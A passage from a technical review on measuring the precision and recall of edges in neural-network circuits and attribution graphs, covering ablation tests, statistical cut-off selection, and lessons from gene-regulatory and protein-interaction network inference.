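Missing reference edges also distort the scores. Suppose a model has 150 true edges and the hand-made reference list contains 100 of them. A method keeps 120 edges, of which 80 are on the list, 30 are true but not on it, and 10 are false.

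| | Scored against the list | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80/120 = 67% | 110/120 = 92% |
| Recall | 80/100 = 80% | 110/150 = 73% |

A partial list of true edges makes a method seem less precise and more complete than it is. Correcting for this requires assumptions about which true edges the list is likely to miss.

Zhang and colleagues' additions to the name circuit show that the lists have gaps. The lists also contain edges that may do nothing, such as those Shi and colleagues removed from the name and year circuits with little loss. A method that correctly drops these edges gets a lower recall score when it is measured against the list.

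Agreement with a hand-made circuit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers who made these circuits relied on ablations, as ACDC does. The hand-made circuit and ACDC's can both miss the same redundant edges, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Ablating features to test a graph

Almost no attribution graph has a hand-made circuit to compare it with, so Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs by intervention. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in each downstream feature's activation. They compared these changes with the graph's estimate of each source's influence on each target along all paths. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, averaged 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). In their plots for three prompts, few source-target pairs had a large influence but no effect, or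 a large effect but little influence.

This is good evidence that the graphs capture something about the original model, but it doesn't measure precision, because a correlation over all pairs doesn't show what share of the edges above a particular cut-off are real. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it wouldn't detect an edge with the wrong sign.

Part of the agreement is nearly automatic. In the earlier toy example, the edge from S to T is 0.8, and ablating S removes the same vector the analyst used to calculate that edge. With attention frozen, T's input must fall by about 0.8, even if the rest of the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues warn that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" and that only knock-on effects are a real test. If S excites T and T excites a later feature U, ablating S will lower T regardless, but U will fall only if the original model responds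 to the change in T as the graph implies.

The ablations also held MLP outputs at precomputed values in the ablated feature's layer and the next two layers, which suppresses knock-on effects within that range. The 0.72 correlation includes pairs within that range and pairs further apart, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone may well be lower.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing those effects. They made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later activations. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further over the following layers, much more in size than in direction, so a short path in an attribution graph has better support than a long one.

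The case studies test specific mechanisms, but coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed a whole group of related features, often by reversing their activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. These results support a separate path for the last digit but don't confirm every edge on it.

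### Ablating every feature in a layer

Ablation can be used to build a graph as well as to check one. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, built one for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, with genes as its tokens. He ablated one SAE feature at a time in 200 cells and recorded the change in every later feature. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by its spread across cells. He kept an edge if |d| was above 0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. He calls these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and he didn't calculate p-values or correct for the number of tests.

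The edges depended on the input cells. With the same SAEs, ablating a feature in layer 0 gave an average of 236 edges into layer 5 on cells from a leukaemia cell line, but 75 on cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. An edge between two features for DNA damage weakened from a d of −3.84 to −1.30.

Kendiukhov checked the edges against a separate list of features that tend to be active together. More than 90% of the features affected by an ablation were on that list, and he concludes that each method validates the other. But the list included nearly every one of the 4,608 features in a layer:

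| Layers | Share of all features on the list | Share of affected features on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Features picked at random would have matched the list almost as often, so the overlap is not evidence for the edges. A high match rate with any reference list can't be interpreted without this comparison.

The study ablated only 30 features in each of four layers, chosen because their genes matched the most entries in databases of known biology. This could bias the results towards well-studied processes. To remove this bias, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough. To reduce the computation, it used 20 cells instead of 200 and measured effects in only three later layers.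 The run took 17.7 hours on a laptop and gave 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of the 56 million candidates.

He describes this as a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 edges found earlier. The two figures aren't comparable, because the studies used different numbers of cells and target layers. The earlier paper also attributes the 52,116 edges to 120 features in four layers, not 30 in one, and its own layer-by-layer counts add up to 164,872. A fairer comparison is the average number of edges from each layer 5 feature into the same later layer:

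| Target layer | 30 annotated features, 200 cells | All 4,065 features, 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 191 | 171 |
| 17 | 62 | 63 |

By this measure, the annotated features were fairly typical, though nobody could have known that without ablating the others.

The exhaustive map changed the list of the most connected features more. Eight of the top 20 had no annotation, so the earlier selection rule would have excluded them. That is about what chance would produce, since 46% of all the features have no annotation. It therefore doesn't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that unannotated hubs dominate the graph. Hubs don't have most of the edges either, as the 72 features with more than 1,000 edges each are 1.8% of the features and have only 6–7% of the edges.

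Using 20 cells also makes the admission rule much weaker. If a change is normally distributed across cells with a mean of zero, d will pass 0.5 in either direction in about 4% of samples of 20 cells, but almost never in samples of 200. Across 56 million candidates, a 4% rate would produce more than two million chance edges, which is more than the total number of edges in the map. The real number must be lower, because the rule about signs removes some and a feature that stays inactive can't pass, but there is no way to tell how much lower without a null distribution.

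The same effect size casts doubt on the paper's claim of massive redundancy. Kendiukhov ablated related features together and divided the joint d by the sum of the separate ones. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three, and he treats anything below 1 as redundancy. But d doesn't add up this way. If three features have equal effects that vary independently between cells, ablating all three triples the average change and multiplies its spread by √3, so the joint d is only √3 times a single one and the ratio is √3/3, or 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.71 for pairs. So if he calculated d here as in the earlier study, features with no redundancy could produce ratios close to his.

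### True of the model or true of biology

An edge can be correct for Geneformer even if it doesn't hold in living cells. Suppose gene C switches on genes A and B, so their activity rises and falls together. A model can then learn to predict B from A, and ablating its feature for A will lower its feature for B. The edge from A to B is real in the model, but reducing the activity of A in a cell won't change B, because A doesn't control B. Similarly, a language model that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia could have a real edge from "capital of Australia" to "Sydney".

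Kendiukhov tested the biological interpretation of the edges from his earlier study against data from experiments that reduce the activity of one gene at a time. Across 282,250 pairs of genes, the edges predicted the direction of the change correctly 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets responded more often than other genes at a significance level of 5%, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

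Even the 56.4% score may overstate how well the edges predict changes in individual genes. In the main Geneformer graph, about 80% of edges have the same sign. If about 61% of the measured changes went in the direction that most edges predict, predictions with the same mix of signs but no information about individual genes would also score about 56.4%.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ran cells from the same experiments through Geneformer. Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes. The test also included 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The responding features matched the known targets in TRRUST, a database of gene regulation, for only three of them. A sparse autoencoder trained on more tissues raised this to five, but these included none of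 the original three, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement. TRRUST covers only a fraction of real regulation, so some of the apparent failures may reflect gaps in the database, a known problem in benchmarks for gene networks.

These results are a good reason not to read the graph as a map of how genes control each other. The edges could still describe the model accurately, since it may have learned which genes are active together without learning which gene controls which.

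Agreement with biology is not good evidence for an edge in the model either. In the first study, 52.9% of the edges between annotated features connected features that shared at least one biological term. Switching to SAEs trained on more tissues, with the same model and cells, raised this to 68.8%. Then changing the cells left it almost unchanged, at 68.5%, although the number of edges fell sharply. This percentage therefore depends heavily on the feature dictionary. Choosing a threshold to maximise it would favour edges that fit known biology, and could delete edges that Geneformer uses.

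## Can a small set of validated edges set the cut-off?

A few hundred validated edges can set a cut-off for precision if the analyst picks them at random from the candidate edges. For any cut-off, the share of sampled edges above it that pass an independent test is roughly the share of all edges above it that are true. The same tests provide much less information about recall, and the cut-off may not work on another graph.

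### From a ranking to a cut-off

The procedure has six steps:

1. Rank the edges by score, and decide what counts as passing the test and what precision to aim for.
2. Divide the ranking into bands and draw random edges from each band.
3. Test those edges with a method that doesn't use the score, such as an intervention in the original model.
4. Estimate the precision above each candidate cut-off.
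5. Choose the loosest cut-off whose lower confidence bound still meets the target.
6. Test fresh edges from above that cut-off.

Much of the work on this question comes from database research. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) worked with biologists who had nine months of video and wanted the frames with hummingbirds, fewer than one in 1,000. A fast model can score every frame, but a person can check only a few. Edges pose a similar problem, because scores are quick to compute and interventions are slow.

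None of the circuit or feature-graph studies described above chose a cut-off this way. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, set theirs by hand and didn't test a random sample of the kept edges to estimate precision.

Suppose the target is 80% and the analyst tests 100 random edges from each of four bands:

| Band (rank) | Passed, of 100 | Precision from the top down to here | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
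| 1–500 | 96 | 96% | 92% |
| 501–1,000 | 88 | 92% | 88% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 70 | 81% | 75% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 35 | 58% | 52% |

The estimate weights each band by its number of edges. For the top 2,000 edges, it is 0.25 × 96% + 0.25 × 88% + 0.5 × 70% = 81%. Pooling the 300 tests without weights would give 85%, because the third band has half the edges but only a third of the tests. The lower bounds are 2.24 standard errors below the estimates, which leaves about a 5% chance that at least one of the four bounds is too high.

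The procedure keeps the top 1,000 edges. The estimated precision of the top 2,000 meets the 80% target, but their true precision could be as low as 75%. If the true precision is 81%, the analyst would have to test most of the 2,000 edges to show that it is above 80%.

Extra tests help most in bands that are large and mixed. Here, the third band contributes about 85% of the variance in the estimate for the top 2,000. Kang and colleagues give each record its own chance of selection, proportional to the square root of its score. A record that scores 0.64 is then eight times as likely to be checked as one that scores 0.01, and it counts for less in the estimate to compensate. They also spread 10% of the selection probability evenly over all records in case the scores are misleading. Their scores run from 0 to 1 and work best when they approximate probabilities, so an analyst would have to rescale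 edge scores first.

### How many edges to test

Suppose the analyst tests 40 random edges from above a single cut-off and 34 pass, which gives a precision of 0.85. The 95% Wilson interval contains the true precisions that are reasonably compatible with this result. Its ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the share that passed, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. For 34 of 40, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.93. For 340 of 400, it is about 0.81 to 0.88. Forty tests can therefore support a claim of 70% precision, but a claim of 80% needs something closer to 400.

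The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when nearly every edge passes. If all 40 pass, both its bounds are 1, wrongly implying that 40 tests prove every edge is true. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.91 to 1.

Both formulas assume that the analyst samples edges one at a time. Sampling sources instead would take fewer ablations, because ablating one feature shows its effect on every later feature, so 20 ablations could test 400 edges. But edges from the same source may tend to pass or fail together. With m edges per source and a correlation of ρ between their results, n tests give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, the 400 tests are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the interval for a pass rate of 85% widens to about 76% to 91%.

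### Trying many cut-offs on the same edges

A common shortcut is to label a validation set and pick a cut-off that reaches the target on it. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that this doesn't guarantee precision or recall. When Kang and colleagues tried it with a precision target of 90%, precision fell below the target in up to 75% of trials and was sometimes as low as 20%.

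Part of the problem is that testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that one will do well by chance. If a cut-off has a true precision of 70%, the chance that at least 34 of 40 random edges pass is 2.4%. If ten such cut-offs each get their own 40 edges, the chance that at least one does this well is 21%. Cut-offs on a single ranking share many of their tested edges, so the increase is smaller, but choosing the cut-off with the best result still favours those that did well by chance.

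Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, correct for this by testing, for each cut-off, the null hypothesis that the share of false items above it exceeds a stated limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of false items if the share were exactly at the limit. For yes-or-no errors, they calculate it from the binomial distribution, counting only the items that the cut-off keeps.

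For example, suppose the target is a precision of 70%, so the limit on false edges is 30%. The analyst fixes four cut-offs in advance and tests 160 random edges from above the loosest one:

| Cut-off | Tested edges above it | Failed | Share that passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 40 | 2 | 95% | 0.0001 |
| Strict | 80 | 11 | 86% | 0.0006 |
| Loose | 120 | 26 | 78% | 0.027 |
| Loosest | 160 | 46 | 71% | 0.40 |

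All four pass rates are above 70%, so the shortcut would take the loosest cut-off. With a 5% error limit, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0125 and accepts only the two strictest. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest cut-off, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure, so it accepts the three strictest. It needs no correction because a false acceptance can happen only if the first bad cut-off in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The analyst has to fix the order before seeing the results. Strict to loose is a natural choice because precision usually falls as the cut-off loosens.

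Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier that could decline to answer, which closely parallels leaving an edge out of a graph. They used 5,000 labelled images to choose a confidence cut-off that would keep the error rate on answered images below 15%, with a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. They excluded cut-offs at which the classifier answered for fewer than 25 images.

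*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives instructions for the same steps and notes that the guarantee holds however good the original model is. With a poor edge score, the procedure would usually accept very few edges or none. But the guarantee requires independent draws from the population that the cut-off will be used on. The binomial p-value also assumes that every edge above the cut-off has the same chance of selection, so a sample drawn by bands needs weighted bounds like those in the earlier table.

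A simpler option is to choose a cut-off freely using half of the tested edges, then check that one cut-off on the other half. This needs no correction for multiple cut-offs. But if the cut-off fails, the analyst can't pick another and check it on the same edges.

### Why a low false positive rate isn't enough

Researchers can also estimate precision from the error rate on false edges, but this works badly when true edges are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible edges are true, and a cut-off keeps 90% of the true edges and 1% of the false ones. It keeps 900 true edges and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%.

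To reach 80% precision at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%. The difference between 1% and 0.02% would be invisible on a ROC curve with the usual axis from 0 to 100%, but clear on a precision-recall curve.

Protein interactions are a real example of rare edges. *A mixture of feature experts approach for protein-protein interaction prediction* reports that about one in 600 yeast protein pairs interact. With edges this rare, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 13%. For human proteins, the paper reports one in several thousand.

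A small set of random pairs can't measure the false positive rate accurately enough to help set the cut-off. A yeast two-hybrid screen tests millions of protein pairs for binding inside yeast cells. In *An empirical framework for binary interactome mapping*, Venkatesan, Rual and colleagues (2009) ran 188 random pairs through such a test and estimated a false positive rate below 0.5%, which allows up to 5,000 false pairs per million tested. Using a model of repeated screens, they estimated about eight per million. To estimate precision, they instead retested a random sample of the pairs the screen had reported, using a different method.

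### When the test misses true edges

The retest, called MAPPIT, works in mammalian cells and misses most real interactions. Venkatesan and colleagues measured how often it misses them, using two reference sets. The positive set had 92 pairs, each supported by several publications that the team had reread. The random set was the same 188 pairs. They used random pairs because these rarely interact, and nobody has a list of pairs that definitely don't.

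MAPPIT detected 34% of the positive pairs that had earlier yeast two-hybrid evidence and 2% of the random pairs. If a share π of a data set is true, the share that passes the retest should be f = 0.34π + 0.02(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (f − 0.02) / (0.34 − 0.02).

They applied this kind of correction to two large screens and to pairs from the literature with only one supporting publication:

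| Data set | Passed the retest | Precision from the formula | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, one publication | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Screen CCSB-HI1 | 27% | 78% | 79% |
| Screen MDC-HI1 | 31% | 91% | 83% |

The published figures come from simulations that include sampling error, which may explain the gap in the last row. Without any correction, only about a quarter of CCSB-HI1 would have seemed true, instead of about three-quarters. The correction also multiplies the sampling error by about three, because it divides by 0.32. The published 79% has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

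Ablating one feature at a time also misses true edges when another route compensates. Suppose 80% of known true edges and 5% of false ones pass an ablation test, and half of the kept edges pass. The formula then gives a precision of (50 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 60%. But the known edges may be unusually easy to detect. If only 65% of ordinary true edges pass, the actual precision is (50 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 75%.

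Braun, Tasan and colleagues (2009), in *An experimentally derived confidence score for binary protein-protein interactions*, warn of this bias towards "better-behaved" reference pairs, although they found no sign that pairs supported by several methods were easier to detect. They used four retests because each detected only 21–36% of the positive set. The four retests and the yeast test together detected 59%. They then trained a statistical model on the reference sets to combine the four retest results into a probability for each pair.

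A simplified calculation shows how much one test result changes the probability that a protein pair is real. Braun and colleagues started from a 78% chance that a pair reported by the screen was real, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. In their version of MAPPIT, 33% of positive pairs and 2 of 92 random pairs passed. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by about 15, which raises the probability to 98%. A failure multiplies the odds by about 0.7, which lowers the probability only to 71%. Deleting every edge that fails one insensitive test would thus remove many true edges. Combining several kinds of ablation could help, but not if they all miss the same redundant edges.

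Reference edges should also resemble the edges under test. *Network-based prediction of protein interactions* tested the top 500 predictions from each of two methods in the laboratory. Because the proteins in one method's top 500 might be unusually easy or hard to test, the researchers also tested 100 known interactions involving those proteins and 100 random pairs of them. *Removing bias against membrane proteins in interaction networks* matches random pairs to known interacting pairs by how many partners each protein has. A circuit study could likewise draw both reference sets from the same heads or features as the kept edges.

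### Why a list of known edges isn't a random sample

Using a list of published edges as the validated set lowers the measured precision, sometimes drastically, because true edges missing from the list count as false. If a cut-off keeps 1,000 edges, of which 800 are true, and the list contains a random 10% of all true edges, the measured precision is about 8% instead of 80%.

Such a list would be good for measuring recall because it is a random sample of the true edges. If 60% of the listed edges are above the cut-off, recall is about 60%. To measure precision, the analyst needs a random sample of the kept edges.

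Real lists tend to favour strong or famous edges, which distorts the choice of cut-off as well as the percentages. Suppose a list contains 20% of strong true edges but only 2% of weak ones:

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 500 | 1,000 |
| True edges kept | 400 strong | 400 strong, 400 weak |
| Real precision | 80% | 80% |
| Kept edges on the list | 80 | 88 |
| Precision against the list | 16% | 8.8% |

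When measured on the list, precision appears to fall by nearly half as the cut-off is loosened, so the analyst would choose the strict cut-off and lose 400 true edges for no benefit. The list also overstates recall. If the model has 500 strong and 1,500 weak true edges, the loose cut-off finds 800 of the 2,000, or 40%. On the list, which has 100 strong and 30 weak edges, it finds 88 of the 130, or 68%.

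Lists may also contain false edges. Braun and colleagues reread the publications behind the interactions they were considering for their positive set and found that 38% of the database entries were wrong, where an entry is one experiment that one database cites for one interaction.

### What positive-unlabelled methods can recover

Positive-unlabelled methods treat the edges outside the list of validated edges as a mixture of true and false ones. The simplest version assumes that every true edge has the same chance c of being on the list and that no false edge is on it. The share of kept edges that are on the list is then c times the precision. Even if c is unknown, the analyst can compare cut-offs, because if this share halves from one cut-off to another, so does the precision.

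Finding precision itself requires c. The safer way to estimate c is to test a random sample of kept edges and count how many of the true ones are on the list. This also gives a direct estimate of precision at one cut-off, and c extends it to others. Another way is to assume that all the highest-scoring edges are true, so if 10 of the top 100 are on the list, c would be 10%. But if only 80 of those 100 are true, c is really 12.5%, and using 10% makes every precision estimate 25% too high.

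If coverage varies in a known way, the analyst can weight each listed edge by one over its chance of appearing on the list. In the example with strong and weak edges, this gives 80/0.2 + 8/0.02 = 800, the correct number of true edges. But the weak half of that estimate depends on only eight listed edges, so chance could easily move it by 140. Weighting also cannot account for kinds of edges that never appear on the list.

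A list of validated edges gives little guidance on where to set the cut-off when the share of true edges it includes is unknown, as a study of gene regulation shows. In *A Posterior Probability Approach for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Young, Yeung and Raftery (2016) used experiments that partly suppress one gene at a time to estimate the probability that each gene regulates another. They compared the results with a database that listed about 4,200 of roughly 42,000 possible pairs as edges, so a random guess would match about 10% of the time. At a probability cut-off of 0.5, 41 of 292 edges (14%) matched the database, and at 0.95, 14 of 76 (18%) did.

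If those probabilities were accurate, at least 95% of the 76 edges should be true. A match rate of 18% doesn't refute that, because the database is a poor standard. Young and colleagues explain that it covers only well-studied regulators, isn't specific to the skin cancer cells in the experiments, and predicts many of its edges from DNA patterns. They also suspect that it lists too many edges, since they wouldn't expect a regulator to affect 10% of its possible targets.

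The 18.4% match rate can't show whether 0.95 is a good cut-off, because the precision it implies depends on how many of the true edges the database contains. Suppose false edges match the database 10% of the time. If the database contains half of the true edges, the retest formula gives the 76 a precision of (18.4 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 21%. If it contains a fifth of them, the precision is (18.4 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 84%. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (Skok Gibbs, 2026) reports that incomplete references are still a problem in this field.

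### Why recall stays unknown

Testing only the kept edges can't show how many true edges the cut-off deleted. Suppose the cut-off keeps 1,000 of a million edges, and 850 of those are true. The analyst then tests 1,000 random edges from the 999,000 deleted ones and finds no true ones. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the deleted edges, or about 3,000, could still be true. Recall, the share of all true edges that were kept, could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 100%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the analyst would have to test about 14,000 deleted edges and find no true ones.

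Testing more edges just below the cut-off helps if most of the missing edges are there. Kang and colleagues also use their square-root weights to set cut-offs for a recall target. But redundant edges can have individual scores of zero, which would scatter them among hundreds of thousands of false edges. Kang and colleagues also note that guaranteeing both a precision and a recall target could require an unlimited number of labels.

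Repeating the search measures only part of recall. Venkatesan and colleagues screened the same three million protein pairs four times and found 240 interactions, of which 49% appeared in more than one screen. From this overlap, they estimated that one screen finds 45% of the interactions the method can detect, and that about six screens would find 90%. But the method detected only 17% of the positive reference set, so even unlimited repeats would miss most real interactions. Rerunning a circuit search on new prompts would likewise miss any edges that the search method can't detect.

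Venkatesan and colleagues combined these rates with the precision estimate to estimate that there are about 130,000 human protein interactions, with a 95% interval of 74,000 to 200,000. Recall can then be estimated from this total. The estimate depends on the 92 reference pairs being typical of all interactions, and nobody has a comparable reference set for an ordinary language model.

### Using the cut-off on another graph

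Kang and colleagues tested whether cut-offs still work when the data change. They chose the cut-offs using every label in the original data, which ruled out sampling error. A cut-off set for 95% precision on clear photographs had 77% precision on foggy ones. A separate cut-off set for 95% recall found only 54% of the hummingbirds. Precision fell from 95% to 89% even on another day of video from the same street. When they chose the cut-off again using a labelled sample of the new data, precision averaged at least 97% in these tests.

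Precision can fall even if the score separates true and false edges equally well on both graphs. Suppose a cut-off keeps 60% of true edges and 0.1% of false ones. If 1% of the possible edges are true, precision is 86%. Doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. If the number of true edges only doubles, only 0.5% of the possible edges are true, and precision falls to 75%.

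Overall precision can also hide differences between layers. If a cut-off keeps 800 edges in late layers with 95% precision and 200 in early layers with 45%, overall precision is 85%. A random sample of 40 would include only about eight early edges, too few to reliably show that precision is low there. An analyst who cares about early layers has to sample them separately and may need a stricter cut-off for them.

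Setting a cut-off for a whole task requires a random sample of prompts as well as edges. Testing 400 edges from one prompt gives a precise estimate for that prompt only. Testing a few edges from each of many prompts gives a better estimate for the task. The calculation should still account for correlation within prompts, since edges from the same prompt may pass or fail together.

Another model's scores may also be on a different scale, so the old cut-off may keep far more or far fewer edges. Testing 40 random edges from the new graph is a quick first check. If precision has fallen from 85% to 50%, about 20 will pass, giving an interval of 35% to 65%, well below the original 85%. If it has fallen only to 75%, about 30 will pass, and the interval of 60% to 86% will still include 85%.

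## How do other fields infer networks and choose their cut-offs?

Biologists who study gene regulation have spent more than two decades ranking possible edges and checking the rankings against incomplete lists of true ones. A cell has thousands of genes and therefore millions of possible regulatory edges, and experiments have confirmed only a small share of them. Biologists usually infer edges from expression levels, which show how active each gene is in a set of samples. As in the Geneformer example, genes whose levels rise and fall together may have no direct link.

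### Separating direct links from indirect ones

ARACNE, an algorithm from 2004, tries to remove the indirect links. In *On The Reconstruction of Interaction Networks with Applications to Transcriptional Regulation*, Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues first score every pair of genes by mutual information, which measures how much the level of one gene reveals about the level of the other and is zero only if the two are independent. They then choose a p-value, find the score that independent genes would reach with only that probability, and drop every pair below it. This step removes most links that are due to chance but keeps the indirect ones.

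The second step uses the data processing inequality. If genes A and C are linked only through B, the mutual information between A and C can't exceed that between A and B or between B and C. ARACNE therefore deletes the weakest edge in every group of three genes that are all connected to each other. If the values are 0.9 for A–B, 0.7 for B–C and 0.4 for A–C, it deletes A–C. This is a mistake if A also acts on C directly, since a direct link can also be the weakest of the three.

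ARACNE checks every group of three even if it has already marked one of the edges for deletion, so, unlike in ACDC, the order of testing doesn't affect the result. Because estimates of mutual information contain errors, an optional tolerance keeps the weakest edge when its value is close to the next weakest. With a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm deletes A–C only if its value is below 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

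Margolin and colleagues prove that ARACNE recovers the network exactly if the mutual information has no errors, all interactions are between pairs, and the network is a tree, with no loops. ARACNE removes the weakest edge from any loop of three genes. They expect this to do little harm because distant genes usually have weak statistical links, but they name one exception, the feed-forward loop, in which A acts on C both directly and through B. These loops are unusually common in biological circuits. Given 1,000 samples from simulated networks of 100 genes and 200 interactions, ARACNE found more than half of the edges and hardly any false ones.

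The graphical lasso handles feed-forward loops better. It estimates the inverse covariance matrix, in which a zero means that two variables are unrelated once all the others are known, provided the data follow a joint bell curve. With three variables, the entry for A and C is zero exactly when their partial correlation is zero:

(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)).

Suppose the correlations are 0.8 for A–B and 0.6 for B–C. If A affects C only through B, the correlation between A and C is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the partial correlation is zero. If the correlation between A and C is 0.55 instead, the partial correlation is 0.07/0.48, or about 0.15, which is evidence of a direct link. ARACNE would delete A–C in both cases because it is the weakest of the three links.

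Estimates from real data are almost never exactly zero, and if there are more variables than samples, the covariance matrix can't be inverted at all. The graphical lasso solves both problems by choosing the matrix Θ that maximises

log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − λ Σ|Θ_ij|,

where S is the covariance in the sample. The first two terms reward a good fit to the data, and the last is a penalty that pushes many entries to exactly zero. The analyst no longer has to choose a cut-off for the edges but has to choose λ, usually by testing which value best predicts data left out of the fit.

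The inverse covariance matrix can also indicate a link between two variables when neither affects the other. Suppose A and B are independent and both raise C. If C is high and A is low, B is probably high, so A and B are correlated once C is known. The matrix therefore has a nonzero entry for A and B.

GENIE3, published in 2010, trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each gene to predict its level from the levels of the other genes. Every split in a tree divides the samples by the level of one gene, and the resulting fall in the target's variance is added to that gene's score. If the target C has a variance of 1, and splits on A remove 0.5 of it while splits on B remove 0.2, the edges from A and B to C score 0.5 and 0.2. This method can detect nonlinear effects, but a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. GENIE3 ranks all the pairs, and the user chooses the cut-off.

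### Testing the rankings on known networks

The largest early comparison was the DREAM5 competition of 2010, described in *TIGRESS*, a paper on one of the entries. Participants received four tables of expression levels with a list of the transcription factors, and had to submit a ranked list of edges for each table. They didn't know which organisms the data came from. The organisers later revealed that one network and its data were simulated, while other tables held real data from the bacterium *E. coli* and from yeast.

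In *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (2012), Marbach and colleagues compared 35 methods, of which 29 were submitted by participants and six were widely used tools. For *E. coli*, they scored the rankings against experimentally validated interactions from the RegulonDB database.

Success on simulated data carried over only partly to real data. *ComHub*, a later method for finding the genes that regulate many others (hubs), combined the predictions of all 35 methods and counted each regulator's outgoing edges. The correlation with the true counts was 0.71 for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*. These correlations measure how well *ComHub* found hubs, so they don't show how accurate the individual edges were. RegulonDB is incomplete, which probably lowers the score for *E. coli*.

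No single method did best on everything, but a combination of their rankings did well across the datasets. A simple way to combine them is to average each edge's rank. An edge that three methods rank 5th, 15th and 40th has an average of 20, so it ranks above an edge that they rank 1st, 2nd and 300th, which has an average of 101. Because this uses only ranks, the methods' scores don't have to be on the same scale. According to *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, a review, combined predictions had already matched the best individual entries in an earlier DREAM competition, even when weak entries were included. A few methods may be enough. In *ComHub*, random sets of six methods reached 85% of the highest correlation for *E. coli* and 90% for the simulated network.

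Marbach and colleagues used the combined ranking to build a network of about 1,700 interactions for *E. coli*, with an estimated precision of about 50%. They then tested 53 previously unknown interactions in the laboratory, and the experiments supported 23 of them, or 43%. The 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 57%, which is consistent with the estimate. This laboratory test is close to the last step of the procedure in the previous section. The example also shows that biologists will accept a precision of about 50% if the edges are leads for further experiments.

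Combining methods can't recover edges that the data don't reveal. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* counted the true edges that every submitted prediction missed in five 100-gene networks from another DREAM competition. Depending on the network, no method could have inferred between 56% and 86% of these edges from the data. For example, if the only experiment switches off gene A, and genes B and C both respond, the result can't show whether A acts on C directly or only through B.

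Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data*, ran a similar comparison for data from individual cells. They used their framework, BEELINE, to test 12 algorithms on about 400 simulated datasets and five real ones. The simulated data came from six small artificial networks and from published models of real gene circuits, in which logical rules determine when each gene is on.

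When Pratapa and colleagues ran the artificial networks through GeneNetWeaver, a simulator that several earlier studies had used, the data didn't show the developmental paths that cells should follow, so they wrote their own simulator, BoolODE, to produce them.

The algorithms were only moderately accurate, and they did better on the artificial networks than on the models of real circuits. The algorithms whose top-ranked edges were most often correct on the models of real circuits also did well on the experimental data. A simulation can therefore be a useful guide if it resembles the real system closely enough. This is some reason to trust benchmarks such as *InterpBench*, but also a reason to want test models with the redundancy of ordinary language models.

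### Where the cut-offs come from

These competitions mostly scored whole rankings, so nobody had to defend a cut-off. Anyone who wants a network has to choose one, and the choices in recent work still look arbitrary. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations*, compared their method, PerturbODE, with several others and used a different rule for almost every one:

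| Method | Cut-off on edge weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NO-TEARS | 0.3 | Its developers recommend it |
| DCDI | 0.5 | Its developers recommend it |
| Bicycle | 0.005 | No other value gave reasonable results |
| DCDFG | Found by search | Gives the largest graph without loops |
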